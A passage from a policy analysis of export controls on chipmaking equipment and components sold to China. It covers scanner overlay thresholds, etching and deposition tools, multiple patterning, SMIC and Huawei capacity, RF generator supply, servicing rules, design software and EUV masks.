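In practice, this formula separates dry ArF scanners from immersion scanners. A lens working in air cannot have an aperture above 1, so no dry scanner could get below 48 nanometres on the formula. A 193-nanometre scanner needs an aperture of at least 1.07 to reach 45 nanometres, which only immersion makes possible.

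The value of K matters as much as the cut-off. With a K of 0.35, the immersion scanner's result is 50 nanometres, so a 45-nanometre limit does not cover it. To reach 45 nanometres, it would need an aperture of 1.5, which is more than water allows. Two governments could therefore set the same 45-nanometre limit with different values of K, and only one of them would control immersion scanners.

### Overlay

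All modern immersion scanners meet the resolution criterion, so BIS divides them by overlay, the alignment error between layers. The US list uses "dedicated chuck overlay", which compares two patterns printed by the same machine. This measure is close to a best case, since errors usually grow when a fab prints successive layers on different scanners.

An error of one or two nanometres matters most when a fab needs two exposures to print a single layer. Suppose the layer's wires and gaps are each 20 nanometres wide, and every second wire comes from the second exposure. If that exposure lands 1.5 nanometres off, the gap on one side of each wire shrinks to 18.5 nanometres and the other grows to 21.5. An error of 2.4 nanometres shrinks the narrow gap to 17.6 nanometres, a loss of 12%. Narrower gaps mean more short circuits. The same errors do much less harm on a 28-nanometre-generation chip,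 whose gaps are about twice as wide.

The limits of 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres therefore grade immersion scanners by how well they suit this kind of work. A fab with a slightly worse scanner can still make the chips, but will have to discard more of them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) put scanners with an overlay of up to 2.40 nanometres in 3B001, which required a licence for every buyer in China. For scanners between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres, it also ended the usual allowance for foreign machines that contain only a small share of US parts. In December 2024 it moved this grade to 3B993, which applies to designated companies. *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (Center for a New American Security, 2025) calls this a loophole because the best immersion scanners are off limits to all of China, but most Chinese companies can buy the rest.

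### Etching

Lam Research, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron are the main suppliers of advanced etching machines. BIS describes these machines by what they can remove and how they work.

The clearest parameter concerns gate-all-around transistors, the newest type, in which the gate wraps around several thin sheets of silicon. To make them, a fab grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, then etches away the silicon-germanium to leave the silicon sheets suspended. BIS controls machines that remove silicon-germanium at least 100 times as fast as silicon. At that ratio, clearing 20 nanometres of silicon-germanium removes about 0.2 nanometres of silicon. Fabs that make older chips have no such layers to clear, so BIS can apply its worldwide licence requirement to the dry-etching version with little effect on those fabs.

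Anisotropic etching machines cut straight down, and fabs use them for nearly every generation of chip. BIS defines which of these machines it controls by their features. A pulsed power source and fast gas valves let a machine alternate quickly between chemical steps, and separately heated zones in the wafer holder keep the etch even from centre to edge. 3B001 covers pulsed machines with valves that switch in under 300 milliseconds and at least 20 heated zones, while 3B993 loosens those limits to 500 milliseconds and 10 zones. A pulsed machine with 400-millisecond valves and 12 zones falls only under 3B993, so it would need a licence if sold to a designated company or a Chinese maker of advanced-node chips, but not if sold to other Chinese buyers.

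Makers of NAND memory also need to etch very deep, narrow holes through their stacks of layers. 3B993 covers machines that etch such holes in insulating material, if the holes are more than 30 times as deep as they are wide and have openings under 100 nanometres. In 2023 the main version of this control was in 3B001 and applied to all of China.

### Deposition

Deposition machines take up more paragraphs of 3B001 than any other class because they differ so much with the material they deposit. Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron sell many kinds of deposition machine. ASM International, a Dutch company separate from ASML, is a leading supplier of machines for atomic layer deposition.

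In atomic layer deposition, the machine lets in a gas that sticks to the wafer in a single layer, flushes out the excess and then lets in a second gas that reacts with the first. Each cycle adds at most about one layer of atoms. The film grows uniformly even on the walls of a deep hole, where ordinary deposition would clog the opening before it finished coating the walls.

BIS identifies many of these machines by the metal they deposit. Copper wiring needs a barrier layer to stop the copper from spreading into the insulator, and in a very narrow channel the barrier leaves little room for copper. Chipmakers therefore use cobalt, ruthenium and molybdenum for some of the finest connections, as well as tungsten deposited without a barrier. 3B001 covers equipment for all of these, and for atomic layer deposition of titanium-aluminium carbide, which helps set the voltage at which a transistor switches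 on.

Other paragraphs define machines by the size of the features they work on. One covers machines that fill channels less than 40 nanometres wide with tungsten. Another covers machines that deposit and cure an insulator over metal lines whose pitch, the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next, is less than 24 nanometres. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose these dimensions to match the metal layers of advanced chips. For some films, 3B993 sets a less demanding threshold. 3B001 covers certain machines that coat holes more than 200 times as deep as they are wide, while 3B993 starts at 50 times.

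Such detailed descriptions are easy to get wrong. After the first controls of October 2022, a commenter told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that a paragraph on tungsten covered machines that had made 90-nanometre chips for more than two decades, and that another on thin cobalt layers covered tools widely used for 65-nanometre chips. BIS narrowed the tungsten paragraph and dropped the cobalt one. It kept a third disputed paragraph until December 2024, then deleted it after finding that the parameters did not describe the intended machines, which other paragraphs covered.

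In the same revision, BIS removed some conditions about the vacuum or inert gas around a wafer between process steps, explaining that transfer pressure can vary between systems and that the list should depend on performance. Basing controls on performance is a good rule for parameters in general, because a toolmaker can change the pressure in a transfer chamber fairly easily, but its customer still needs the film that the tool deposits.

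### Ion implantation and annealing

Applied Materials and Axcelis, both American, have long led the market for ion implanters. The implanters in 3B001 do fairly specialised work, such as firing oxygen into heated silicon. The machines that most fabs use for doping transistors are in 3B994, which covers volume-production implanters for 300-millimetre wafers that meet any one of these descriptions:

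- a beam current between 1 microampere and 5 milliamperes, with an energy between 5 and 300 kiloelectronvolts
- a current above 5 milliamperes, with an energy below 5 kiloelectronvolts
- an angular accuracy of 0.1 degrees or better

Low energy keeps the implanted atoms near the surface, as small transistors require. Accurate angles matter because tall, closely spaced fins can block the beam from reaching one another. But the first description fits much of the implantation equipment in any modern fab. Current and energy do not distinguish advanced from ordinary production very well, so BIS restricts these machines according to the buyer.

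Entry 3B993 covers annealing machines that heat a 300-millimetre wafer above 1,000°C for less than two milliseconds. The short time stops the implanted atoms from drifting out of place, which matters more as transistors shrink. Applied Materials and Veeco in the United States and Screen in Japan sell equipment for such brief heating. The same entry covers vacuum annealing machines that make copper, cobalt or tungsten flow into narrow channels without leaving voids.

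### Inspection and measurement

KLA is the largest supplier of inspection and measurement machines, and Applied Materials, ASML and Japan's Hitachi High-Tech also make some. Apart from machines that inspect EUV masks, which BIS controls for all of China, most of the relevant parameters are in 3B993:

- **Defects:** machines that find flaws of 21 nanometres or less on patterned 300-millimetre wafers, if they use light shorter than 400 nanometres or certain kinds of electron beam.
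- **Wafer shape:** stand-alone machines that measure a wafer before exposure so that an EUV scanner, or an immersion scanner with an aperture above 1.3, can correct its focus or overlay.
- **Overlay:** machines that measure alignment to within 0.5 nanometres, if they can also switch wavelength in under 25 milliseconds or work as part of the machine that coats and develops the resist.

3B994 adds optical machines with software for measuring non-planar transistors. The software makes the machine's purpose clear, whereas a defect limit of 21 nanometres is a judgement about how small a flaw an ordinary fab needs to find.

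The controls on machines that measure wafer shape and overlay support the limits on scanners. With a good measuring machine, a fab can measure the error on one batch of wafers and correct the next, and so get better results from a mediocre scanner. A Chinese company outside the designated group can buy either kind of measuring machine more easily than a scanner with an overlay below 1.50 nanometres.

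### How immersion scanners make 7-nanometre chips

The 36-nanometre resolution of an immersion scanner is the width of a single line or gap. The smallest pitch it can print in one exposure is therefore about 72 nanometres, and working fabs stay closer to 80. The tightest wiring on a typical 7-nanometre chip has a pitch of about 40. Multiple patterning makes up the difference by building one layer from several coarser patterns. The simplest version goes like this:

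1. The fab covers the layer it wants to pattern with a durable film, called a hard mask, and coats that with photoresist.
2. The scanner prints every second line, at a pitch of 80 nanometres. The fab develops the resist and etches these lines into the hard mask.
3. The fab strips off the resist and applies a new coat. The scanner then prints the missing lines, shifted by 40 nanometres.
4. A second etch adds these lines to the hard mask, which now has a pitch of 40 nanometres.
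5. A final etch cuts the complete pattern into the layer below.

Overlay matters in the third step, but another method depends on it less. The fab prints lines at a pitch of 80 nanometres, coats them with an even film and etches the film off all horizontal surfaces, leaving it only on the sides of the lines. It then removes the original lines, which leaves two thin walls for each one, at a pitch of 40 nanometres. Repeating the process reduces the pitch to 20 nanometres.

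In this second method, the thickness of the film largely sets the spacing between the lines. The fab still needs accurately placed extra exposures to cut the lines into separate pieces. But a scanner with an overlay error above the 1.50-nanometre limit can still be accurate enough, so the overlay limit is a weaker barrier than it appears.

None of this requires a scanner built for advanced chips. TSMC used immersion scanners and no EUV to make its first generation of 7-nanometre chips, which entered volume production in 2018. SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips by 2022, according to the American Enterprise Institute.

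The method is slower and more expensive, and it yields fewer working chips. A 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and about a dozen layers need two to four exposures each. The same report estimates that Chinese fabs use one and a half to two times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. Each extra exposure also adds coating, etching and measurement steps, so the fab needs more machines for those steps to produce the same output.

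Extra steps lower yield because each one is another chance to ruin a chip. If every added exposure spoiled 1% of the dies, doubling the exposures on twelve layers would lose about 11% of them, and quadrupling the exposures would lose about 30%. The penalty rises as features shrink. The American Enterprise Institute cites estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40–50% more than TSMC's and has yields as low as 20%. Those figures are not a guide to 7-nanometre production, which TSMC ran commercially using the same repeated exposures.

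### What SMIC and Huawei produce

China bought 15 to 20 immersion scanners a year from ASML in 2021 and 2022, and 90 in 2024, according to McGuire. The 2024 figure was 70% of ASML's immersion sales. Many of these machines went to companies that also make older chips, so the purchases are a better guide to how many advanced chips China could make than to how many it is making.

In November 2025 McGuire reported that China still could not make logic chips more advanced than 7 nanometres at scale, and that it was "likely" producing some 7-nanometre AI chips. He estimated that China was three generations behind the leading chipmakers, up from two in 2019. The best Chinese AI chips had about 20% of the processing power of the best American ones, and based on Huawei's and Nvidia's published plans, this would fall to 4% by the end of 2027.

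Huawei reportedly shipped 800,000 of its Ascend AI accelerators in 2025. Those shipments are little evidence of what SMIC can make, because most of the accelerators used dies that TSMC had made before US sanctions took effect. Huawei's target for 2026, as that stock ran out, was 1.6 million logic dies. The American Enterprise Institute judges that China's several hundred immersion scanners can "almost certainly" print that many, though this is a forecast rather than a count of finished chips. The institute's report also puts China's current output at only 1–2% of the capacity of the US-led chip industry.

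The forecast is easy to believe as far as scanners are concerned. Most of the machines bought in 2024 can process at least 275 wafers an hour, so one running all year without a break would make about 2.4 million passes over a wafer. The report's conclusion that the 90 machines could support "several million" 7-nanometre-class wafers is optimistic. Together they could make about 216 million passes a year, enough for about two million wafers at roughly 100 exposures each, and stops for repairs would reduce that number. A higher total is possible only if older scanners handle the less demanding layers.

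Huawei's target needs far less than that. If a wafer holds 80 large dies and 20% of them work, 1.6 million good dies take 100,000 wafers, or about 10 million passes. That would require four or five scanners at full speed, or perhaps ten in normal conditions. Even if these assumptions are off by a factor of three, scanners are unlikely to be limiting Huawei now. The limit is more likely to be yield, the supply of other machines, or memory and packaging.

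### Whether to list every immersion scanner

The proposal to deny China all immersion scanners predates the present controls. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, set up by Congress, recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan presume denial of export licences for both EUV and immersion scanners. CSIS expected the three governments' 2023 agreement to cover both types. Instead, the country-wide controls cover only some immersion scanners, with the cutoff at an overlay of 1.50 nanometres. The MATCH Act would extend them to immersion scanners generally.

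McGuire points to China's dependence on these machines as well as the evasion of controls on named companies. China cannot make advanced chips without the machines, and only Dutch and Japanese companies sell them. One of his proposals would apply 3B993 and 3B994 to the whole country. He says these entries include all DUV lithography tools, but 3B993 only covers tools with an overlay of up to 2.40 nanometres, so older immersion scanners would be left out. His other proposal would include them because it covers every machine that can process 300-millimetre wafers, the only size that advanced fabs use. Most fabs at 90 nanometres and below also use that size, so the measure would hold back China's production of ordinary chips too. McGuire sees this as an advantage because he expects China to make 47% of the world's older-generation chips by 2027.

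The American Enterprise Institute report recommends a narrower measure, a country-wide presumption of denial for scanners that pass technical thresholds such as aperture and overlay. It says this would not stop every immersion scanner. The report presents this as a move away from controls based on what the buyer claims to be making, but BIS already classifies scanners by wavelength, resolution and overlay. The larger gap is that the restriction on the middle grade applies only to certain buyers.

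Multiple patterning makes any threshold within the immersion class hard to defend, because a fab can compensate for poor overlay by measuring better, using the side-wall method or accepting more waste. If the aim is to stop 7-nanometre production, the natural boundary is between dry and immersion scanners, which the resolution formula already separates.

The suppliers could lose a lot of business under a ban. ASML's sales to China were nearly $12 billion in 2024, more than a third of its revenue. CNAS, which favours the ban, concedes that ASML, Tokyo Electron and Nikon would bear the commercial losses while American chipmakers and AI companies would gain from weaker Chinese competition. China would probably retaliate. A ban would also hurt the makers of ordinary chips, who have a legitimate use for the same scanners. Huawei's target requires only a small number of machines, which suggests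 that this legitimate use is large.

Companies that commented on the 2022 US rules also told the Bureau of Industry and Security that unilateral US controls encourage foreign firms to design American parts out of their products, which weakens both American suppliers and the controls. This is a serious argument against using US rules to block Dutch scanners, but it is much weaker if the Dutch and Japanese governments impose the ban themselves.

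Critics also say that a ban would speed up China's work on its own scanners. CNAS replies that China has pursued self-sufficiency for more than a decade and will continue regardless of the rules. It adds that denying maintenance for China's existing scanners would force the country's few lithography engineers to choose between repairing old tools and developing new ones. The first argument is convincing about China's intentions, but a ban could still speed up the work by guaranteeing customers for Chinese toolmakers. The second is plausible, but it supports ending servicing more than banning sales, and CNAS does not estimate how long the delay would be.

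On balance, the technical case for treating all immersion scanners alike is strong, but a ban on new sales would work slowly. China already owns far more scanners than Huawei's 2026 target requires, so the ban would mainly limit expansion in later years. Its effect on existing production would depend on how long those scanners kept running, which depends on spare parts and ASML's engineers.

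## Machine parts, software and servicing

Toolmakers buy many of the parts in their machines from other companies. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which collected data from the five leading toolmakers, reported in *Selling the Forges of the Future* (October 2025) that such companies often buy half or more of their components from outside suppliers. *国产替代核心部件，百舸争流加速崛起* (2022), a Chinese brokerage report on the parts industry, puts purchased parts at about 90% of a toolmaker's cost of sales and estimates that the world parts market was worth $50 billion in 2021.

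A Chinese company that cannot import an advanced etching machine may still be able to import the modules that are hardest to make and build the rest. Ball (2025), in *Export Control Loopholes*, told a House subcommittee that uncontrolled components let Chinese companies rebuild advanced equipment, and that US and allied firms may still sell China some components of EUV scanners. The same parts keep imported machines running, so controlling them can also affect machines that China already owns.

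### What the main parts do and who makes them

The **projection optics** of a scanner shrink the pattern on the mask, usually to a quarter of its size, and focus it on the wafer. The German company Carl Zeiss SMT is ASML's only supplier of lenses and mirrors. ASML warned in its 2024 annual report, quoted by the House Select Committee on the CCP, that without Zeiss it would "effectively cease to be able to conduct our business". According to McGuire, if an EUV mirror were the size of the Earth, its largest bump would be less than two centimetres high. Chinese toolmakers have no comparable optics and have turned to less efficient workarounds. Optics would probably take China longer to replace than any other part described here.

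The **light source** of a DUV scanner is a gas laser. Cymer, an American subsidiary of ASML, and Gigaphoton of Japan supply most of these lasers. In an EUV scanner, a carbon dioxide laser from the German company Trumpf strikes the tin droplets. The laser in an immersion scanner fires up to 6,000 pulses per second, which slowly erodes the electrodes in its gas chamber. Service engineers have to replace the chamber regularly, so a fab that can no longer get new chambers will eventually be unable to run the scanner.

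**Precision stages** carry the mask and the wafer past the light at high speed and keep them aligned to within a few nanometres. ASML designs its stages as part of the scanner. Many companies sell precise stages for other purposes, so a Chinese toolmaker can easily buy one. It may still not be accurate enough for a scanner, because any extra error in the stage adds to overlay error, the misalignment between layers of the chip.

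An **electrostatic chuck** is a ceramic plate that holds the wafer flat inside an etching or deposition machine. A voltage on electrodes inside the plate attracts the wafer, and heaters and cooling channels control the wafer's temperature. The US entry for advanced etching machines, with its minimum of 20 separately controlled zones, partly describes the chuck. Japanese ceramics companies such as NGK, Kyocera and Shinko Electric are important suppliers, and some toolmakers make their own. Plasma wears the surface away, so fabs need replacements for as long as the machine runs.

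An **RF power generator** supplies the alternating current that creates the plasma, and an **impedance-matching network** gets that power into the chamber. According to Zhu and Zhang (2024), in *半导体射频电源专题*, a brokerage report on RF power supplies, chipmaking generators mostly work between 2 and 60 megahertz, and the main difficulties are stability, precise control and matching. Generators and their cables normally have an impedance of 50 ohms. If the plasma behaves like a simple resistance of R ohms, some of the power bounces back:

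share of power reflected = ((R − 50) ÷ (R + 50))²

The matching network sits between the generator and the chamber and adjusts its capacitors until the load on the generator is 50 ohms. Without it, a plasma with an impedance of 5 ohms would reflect 67% of the power. The plasma's impedance changes whenever the gas or pressure does, so a machine that switches gases several times a second needs a network that can adjust that quickly.

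The 2022 brokerage report says a few suppliers often hold 80–90% of the market for a single type of part, and names MKS and Advanced Energy, both American, as leaders in power supplies. But Zhu and Zhang put the combined share of those two and Japan's Daihen at only about 53% of the world market for RF generators in 2022. The market for generators for the most demanding uses may be more concentrated. A control on all RF generators would need Japan's support and would still leave smaller suppliers to deal with.

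**Vacuum pumps** remove air and spent gases from the chamber. Edwards of Britain is a leading maker, and its rivals include Ebara of Japan and Pfeiffer of Germany. Laboratories and many other industries use similar pumps, so pumps are harder to restrict than scanner optics and probably easier to replace.

### When a part counts as "specially designed"

The US list covers many parts only as components "specially designed" for a listed machine, and the definition of that phrase works in two steps. A component for use in or with a listed machine is covered at first. It then escapes if any of several exceptions applies:

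- BIS has ruled that the component does not need the stricter control.
- It is a simple item such as a screw, washer or spring.
- It has the same function, performance and equivalent form and fit as a part of some other machine in production, and that machine is either unlisted or subject only to anti-terrorism controls.
- Its maker developed it for general use, or for both listed and less restricted machines, and has documents from the time to prove it.

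Suppose a supplier develops a generator with an unusual pulsing pattern for one advanced etching machine. The generator falls under 3B001, like the machine itself. A standard model that is also used in older etching machines is not covered by 3B001. It may fall under 3B991, which has only anti-terrorism controls, or under EAR99, the residual category for items not on the list.

The exceptions protect ordinary trade, since without them a common pump would become a restricted item once fitted to an advanced machine. They also tend to exempt modules that many machines can share. McGuire says toolmakers often design machines to accept competing components from several vendors, and such interchangeable parts are the most likely to be exempt. A control aimed at China's toolmakers therefore has to list the important modules directly or restrict the buyers.

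### One generator, three buyers

In December 2024 BIS added 140 Chinese companies to the Entity List, including the toolmakers Naura, Piotech and ACM Research, according to TechNode's *US adds 140 Chinese semiconductor firms to Entity List* (2024). The table shows what happens if a supplier sells the same RF generator to a listed toolmaker, to an unlisted affiliate of that toolmaker, or to a Chinese distributor.

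| Buyer | US generator in 3B991 | US generator in EAR99 | Generator made in Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed toolmaker | Needs a licence because of the Entity List | Needs a licence because of the Entity List | Usually needs no US licence |
| Unlisted affiliate | Needs a licence if the seller knows it will help build chipmaking equipment | Usually needs none, unless the seller knows it will go to the listed parent | Usually needs no US licence |
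| Distributor | Needs a licence if the seller knows of a listed final buyer or a toolmaking use | Needs a licence if the seller knows of a listed final buyer | Usually needs no US licence |

In every row, a US generator also needs a licence if the seller knows that it will help make chips at an advanced-node fab.

BIS has suspended its rule on firms at least half-owned by listed companies, which would have placed a majority-owned subsidiary under the same restrictions as its parent. For now, the end-use rule for toolmaking is the main restriction on sales to such a subsidiary, and it covers only items on the US control list. Whether an item is classified as 3B991, which is on that list, or EAR99, which is not, can therefore decide whether the subsidiary can buy it, though the difference hardly matters for the listed parent.

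A distributor that buys for stock may not have a customer yet, so the American supplier may not know who the end user will be. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and a supplier cannot deliberately ignore warning signs. If the distributor later sells the generator to Piotech, it needs a licence for that transfer within China, but if it doesn't apply for one, BIS is unlikely to find out. IAPS notes that inspections in China require permission from the Chinese authorities. Medill on the Hill's *House committee warns export control loopholes are accelerating China’s chipmaking* (2025) reported that witnesses before Congress also complained of staff shortages at BIS.

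The Japanese column is the largest gap. BIS applies its widest foreign direct product rule for chipmaking tools to 16 designated companies. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* describes them as Huawei-connected fabs and research centres, SMIC subsidiaries and a memory maker linked to the Chinese chipmaker YMTC. Most of the listed toolmakers are not among the 16, so US rules would normally cover a generator made in Japan only if it had enough controlled American content.

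### How many parts China still buys

On 20 November 2025 a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee held a hearing on chipmaking tools and their subcomponents. Its chairman, Bill Huizenga, said that the United States and its allies "continue to provide China with the essential components" for its own tools, and that China was stockpiling them (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks*, 2025). McGuire testified that Chinese toolmakers had kept buying from allied suppliers and that this had significantly weakened the US measures. He named Japan and the United States as the two largest sources of component systems.

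Neither Huizenga nor McGuire gave a total for these sales. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that China spent $38 billion with the five toolmakers in 2024, which was 66% more than in 2022 and made up 39% of their worldwide revenue. The $38 billion covers the five companies' machines and services, but not independent suppliers' sales to Chinese toolmakers.

Huajin Securities' *恒运昌（688785.SH）新股覆盖研究* (2026), a brokerage note on the Chinese generator maker Hengyunchang, puts China's market for RF power systems at 6.56 billion yuan in 2024 and domestic suppliers' share at under 12%. That implies foreign sales of at least 5.8 billion yuan, or about $800 million. But Zhu and Zhang put the market at only $97 million in 2022, with Taiwan included. Growth is unlikely to explain so large a difference, so the higher figure probably includes more kinds of equipment, and it may also include spares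 for fabs as well as parts for new Chinese machines.

The dependence is better established than its size. Hengyunchang's *招股说明书（申报稿）*, a draft share prospectus, puts the domestic share at under 7% in 2023. A company raising money has reason to stress how much of the market it could still win, but Hengyunchang's 2024 revenue of 541 million yuan is consistent with a small domestic share.

Hengyunchang's sales since the December 2024 listings are more surprising, because its managers expected revenue to fall by 5–10% in 2025, after rises of 106% and 66% in the two previous years. Piotech is both a customer and a shareholder, according to Hengyunchang's annual report for 2025, *2025年年度报告*. If Piotech and other toolmakers had suddenly lost their foreign generators, Hengyunchang should have sold many more of its own. The toolmakers may have used stockpiles, bought Japanese generators or bought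 through distributors. One company's sales are not enough to show which, but they give no sign of a sudden shortage.

China is replacing whole machines faster than these parts. According to industry association figures reported in *China’s chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment* (Van Gerven, 2026), the domestic share of equipment was 35% in 2025, up ten percentage points in a year, and above 40% for etching and deposition. Yole Group's *China’s semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* gives a lower figure of 23.2% for 2025, up from 8% in 2021. Both figures are well above the domestic share of RF power systems a year earlier. *Inside Beijing’s Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Tavenner, 2026) finds that Chinese toolmakers gained ground in ion implantation, deposition, etching and cleaning, but remained weak in lithography.

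Etching machines and many deposition machines need RF power, so some machines counted as domestic must contain foreign generators. A ban on parts could therefore hurt China in the same classes of machine where a ban on finished machines is losing its effect. An executive at a Taiwanese toolmaker took the opposing view in KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*, saying that there are Chinese versions of every foreign tool, material and component, though their durability, reliability and performance may be lower. That may be true, but a domestic share below 12% suggests that buyers still cared about the difference in 2024. The gap may not last, because GMT8 Press reports that Hengyunchang's second generation of generators can support 28-nanometre processes, and the company has since launched a third.

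### How US and allied rules differ

The United States and its allies restrict components specially designed for the machines that they deny to all of China. They differ more on which buyers they restrict. According to McGuire, the United States has listed most of China's toolmakers, while its allies do not restrict exports to them. The United States also blocks all American tools for advanced Chinese fabs, while allied governments block only certain advanced machines.

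Rules on servicing differ even more between the United States and its allies. Since October 2022 the United States has barred its citizens and companies from servicing any equipment at an advanced Chinese fab without a licence, and American toolmakers stopped visits and remote support. The allies largely allow servicing, and their companies still have staff at SMIC and Huawei sites. ASML has a repair centre in Beijing. In 2023 and 2024 it applied for US licences to send items to SwaySure and SiEn, two Chinese chipmakers, and to its own repair subsidiaries in China. BIS had approved none of the applications that the House Select Committee on the CCP saw, but ASML can generally supply the same customers from the Netherlands without US permission.

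Such differences can affect which toolmakers get the sales. By the committee's figures, the three American toolmakers' sales to companies already under US restrictions fell by 56% between 2022 and 2024, to $786 million, while ASML's and Tokyo Electron's combined sales to these companies more than tripled as a share of their revenue. In 2024, ASML's sales to them were $2.98 billion and Tokyo Electron's were $1.23 billion. The figures do not separate out sales of parts, and ASML sells scanners that no American company makes. But Tokyo Electron competes directly with American toolmakers, so a US restriction on an interchangeable part could shift sales to Japan in the same way.

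McGuire and the committee both want BIS to use foreign direct product rules to stop allied countries' components from reaching Chinese toolmakers. The committee also wants BIS to ask industry which components are critical and to update the list every year. The MATCH Act names parts for such a review. The summary of BIS's November 2026 chip rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, mentions neither parts nor servicing.

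For servicing, both propose using General Prohibition 10, a US rule that forbids anyone to service or use an item they know was obtained by breaking export rules. BIS would issue guidance that advanced Chinese fabs have probably acquired equipment or made chips in violation of the rules, so foreign engineers would need licences to work there. The argument is weak for any scanner that ASML sold lawfully under Dutch rules. The committee also suggests allowing some service where it protects the integrity of a machine, and gives lithography as an example. Read broadly, that exception would cover the machines whose owners depend most on foreign engineers.

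### Chip-design software

Electronic design automation (EDA) software turns a description of what a chip should do into the shapes on its masks, and checks that the design will work. Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, a German-owned company with large American operations, dominate the market. Chinese companies such as Empyrean sell alternatives, but these tools cover some steps of advanced digital design less well than others.

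Since 2022, US entry 3D006 has covered certain software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors. Like the controls on silicon-germanium etching, it uses the transistor type to separate the newest chips from older ones. The 7-nanometre AI chips that China can make use fin-shaped transistors, so 3D006 does not cover the ordinary software needed to design them.

In late May 2025 BIS went much further, sending letters that required the three leading companies to obtain licences to supply a broad range of design software and technology to customers in China. It withdrew the requirement in early July as part of a trade truce in which China was to resume exports of rare earths. The 2022 entry remained in force.

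Six weeks is too short to show what a lasting ban would do. A supplier can refuse updates, support and new licence keys, but customers can keep using the software on their computers until their licences expire, and unlicensed copies are hard to stop. A long ban would have more effect, because designers need new versions and files that match each fab's process. The episode shows that a control can be lifted for reasons unrelated to its technical value. In *Ranking Member Kamlager-Dove Delivers Opening Remarks* (Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, 2025), the subcommittee's senior Democrat complained that the administration had turned export controls into a bargaining tool, and that pausing the affiliates rule gave Chinese companies a year to find workarounds.

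### How long machines run without service

CNAS argues that China's immersion scanners would degrade significantly within a year if ASML stopped servicing them. It cites one expert who says that ASML's machines need maintenance from the company about every six months, and adds that continued servicing could extend their lives to 30 years. McGuire goes further in one passage, saying that China "likely could not continue to operate" its DUV machines without ASML, but elsewhere he says only that restrictions on servicing would probably degrade China's advanced production.

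A six-month service interval doesn't show how long a machine would run without servicing. Some faults, such as a failed laser chamber, stop a scanner until somebody replaces the part. Others make it slower or less accurate. A scanner whose overlay error has grown from 1.5 to 3 nanometres may no longer suit a 7-nanometre line, but it can still make chips for cars.

When McGuire testified, advanced Chinese fabs had gone three years without American service. He reported that SMIC South and similar fabs were still running, adding capacity and improving their yields, and he credited help from allied companies. Stocks of spares, local engineers and parts from other suppliers may have helped too. This is good evidence that a line can keep running without one country's service. But American companies mainly make etching, deposition and inspection machines, and ASML still maintains the scanners, so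 it is weak evidence about scanners.

China also has many scanners to draw on for parts. Suppose it has 300 immersion scanners and loses 30% of the working ones every year after ASML leaves. It would have 210 after one year and about 100 after three. Huawei's 2026 target needs only ten to thirty scanners, so China could keep its AI chip lines going for several years by taking parts and machine time from ordinary chipmaking. The 30% is an assumption, and the most accurate scanners might fail sooner than the rest. But the number of working scanners would have to fall much faster than this for a service ban to stop Huawei's chip production within a year.

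A ban would still raise costs and reduce the number of chips China could make in later years, and it would affect machines already sold, which a sales ban cannot. But it would also keep out some of the few outsiders who can see how Chinese fabs use their equipment. The House Select Committee on the CCP wants toolmakers to inspect fabs routinely to check that permitted machines make only permitted chips, and ASML would struggle to do that if its engineers were no longer allowed inside.

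## Consumables and materials: masks, resists, gases and quartz

A fab stops printing wafers the day it runs out of photoresist, though it may keep running for years after losing its foreign engineers. Buyers can stockpile to protect themselves against a ban. Most consumables are also used to make ordinary chips, so a ban affects many more factories than its intended targets.

If shipments stop completely and the fab keeps using the material at its normal rate, the length of the stoppage is roughly:

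stoppage = time to replace the material − the shorter of stock and shelf life

Photoresist changes chemically as it ages, and makers typically guarantee it for six months to a year in cold storage. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, a leading Japanese supplier, takes up to two years to develop a new resist, according to the Taipei Times (2019). A fab with a 12-month stock of a resist that keeps for nine months would lose 15 months of production if a replacement took two years. Quartz parts don't spoil, so only money and warehouse space limit the stock. Many process gases keep for a year or more, but they are toxic or flammable, so safety rules limit how much a site can hold.

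### EUV masks, blanks and pellicles

An EUV mask has to be a mirror, like the scanner's optics. It starts as a blank, a plate of glass that hardly expands when heated, coated with about 40 pairs of molybdenum and silicon layers. The mask maker then cuts the circuit pattern into a light-absorbing film on top. A flaw in the blank can reappear on every chip, so buyers grade blanks mainly by their defects. Two Japanese companies, Hoya and AGC, make nearly all EUV blanks. The largest chipmakers produce most of their own EUV masks, and specialists such as Japan's Dai Nippon Printing sell masks to others.

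Mitsui Chemicals of Japan makes EUV pellicles, the membranes that protect finished masks, under licence from ASML. The light crosses the pellicle twice because the mask reflects it, so a pellicle that lets through 90% of the light on each pass lets through only 81% overall, and the scanner takes longer to expose each wafer. Some chipmakers have printed EUV layers without a pellicle and inspected their masks more often, so a ban on pellicles would increase costs and defects but not stop production.

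The US list controls exports of EUV masks to the most countries, mask blanks to fewer, and pellicles to the fewest. The entry for blanks covers plates with a molybdenum-silicon reflector that are specially designed for EUV and meet the SEMI P37 industry standard, according to the copy published by the distributor Westcon-Comstor. BIS added the wider control on masks in September 2024. The US chip industry's trade body commended BIS for aligning that rule with allied controls (SIA, 2024).

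Oddly, masks have the strictest control. A finished mask can print only one layer of one chip, so it is of little use to anyone else, whereas a blank can be made into any mask. Blanks also come from fewer companies.

Japan and the EU control EUV blanks because they follow the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which about 40 countries agree on a common list. Japan added EUV pellicles in 2023, and the EU added pellicles and further masks in 2025.

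### Photoresists

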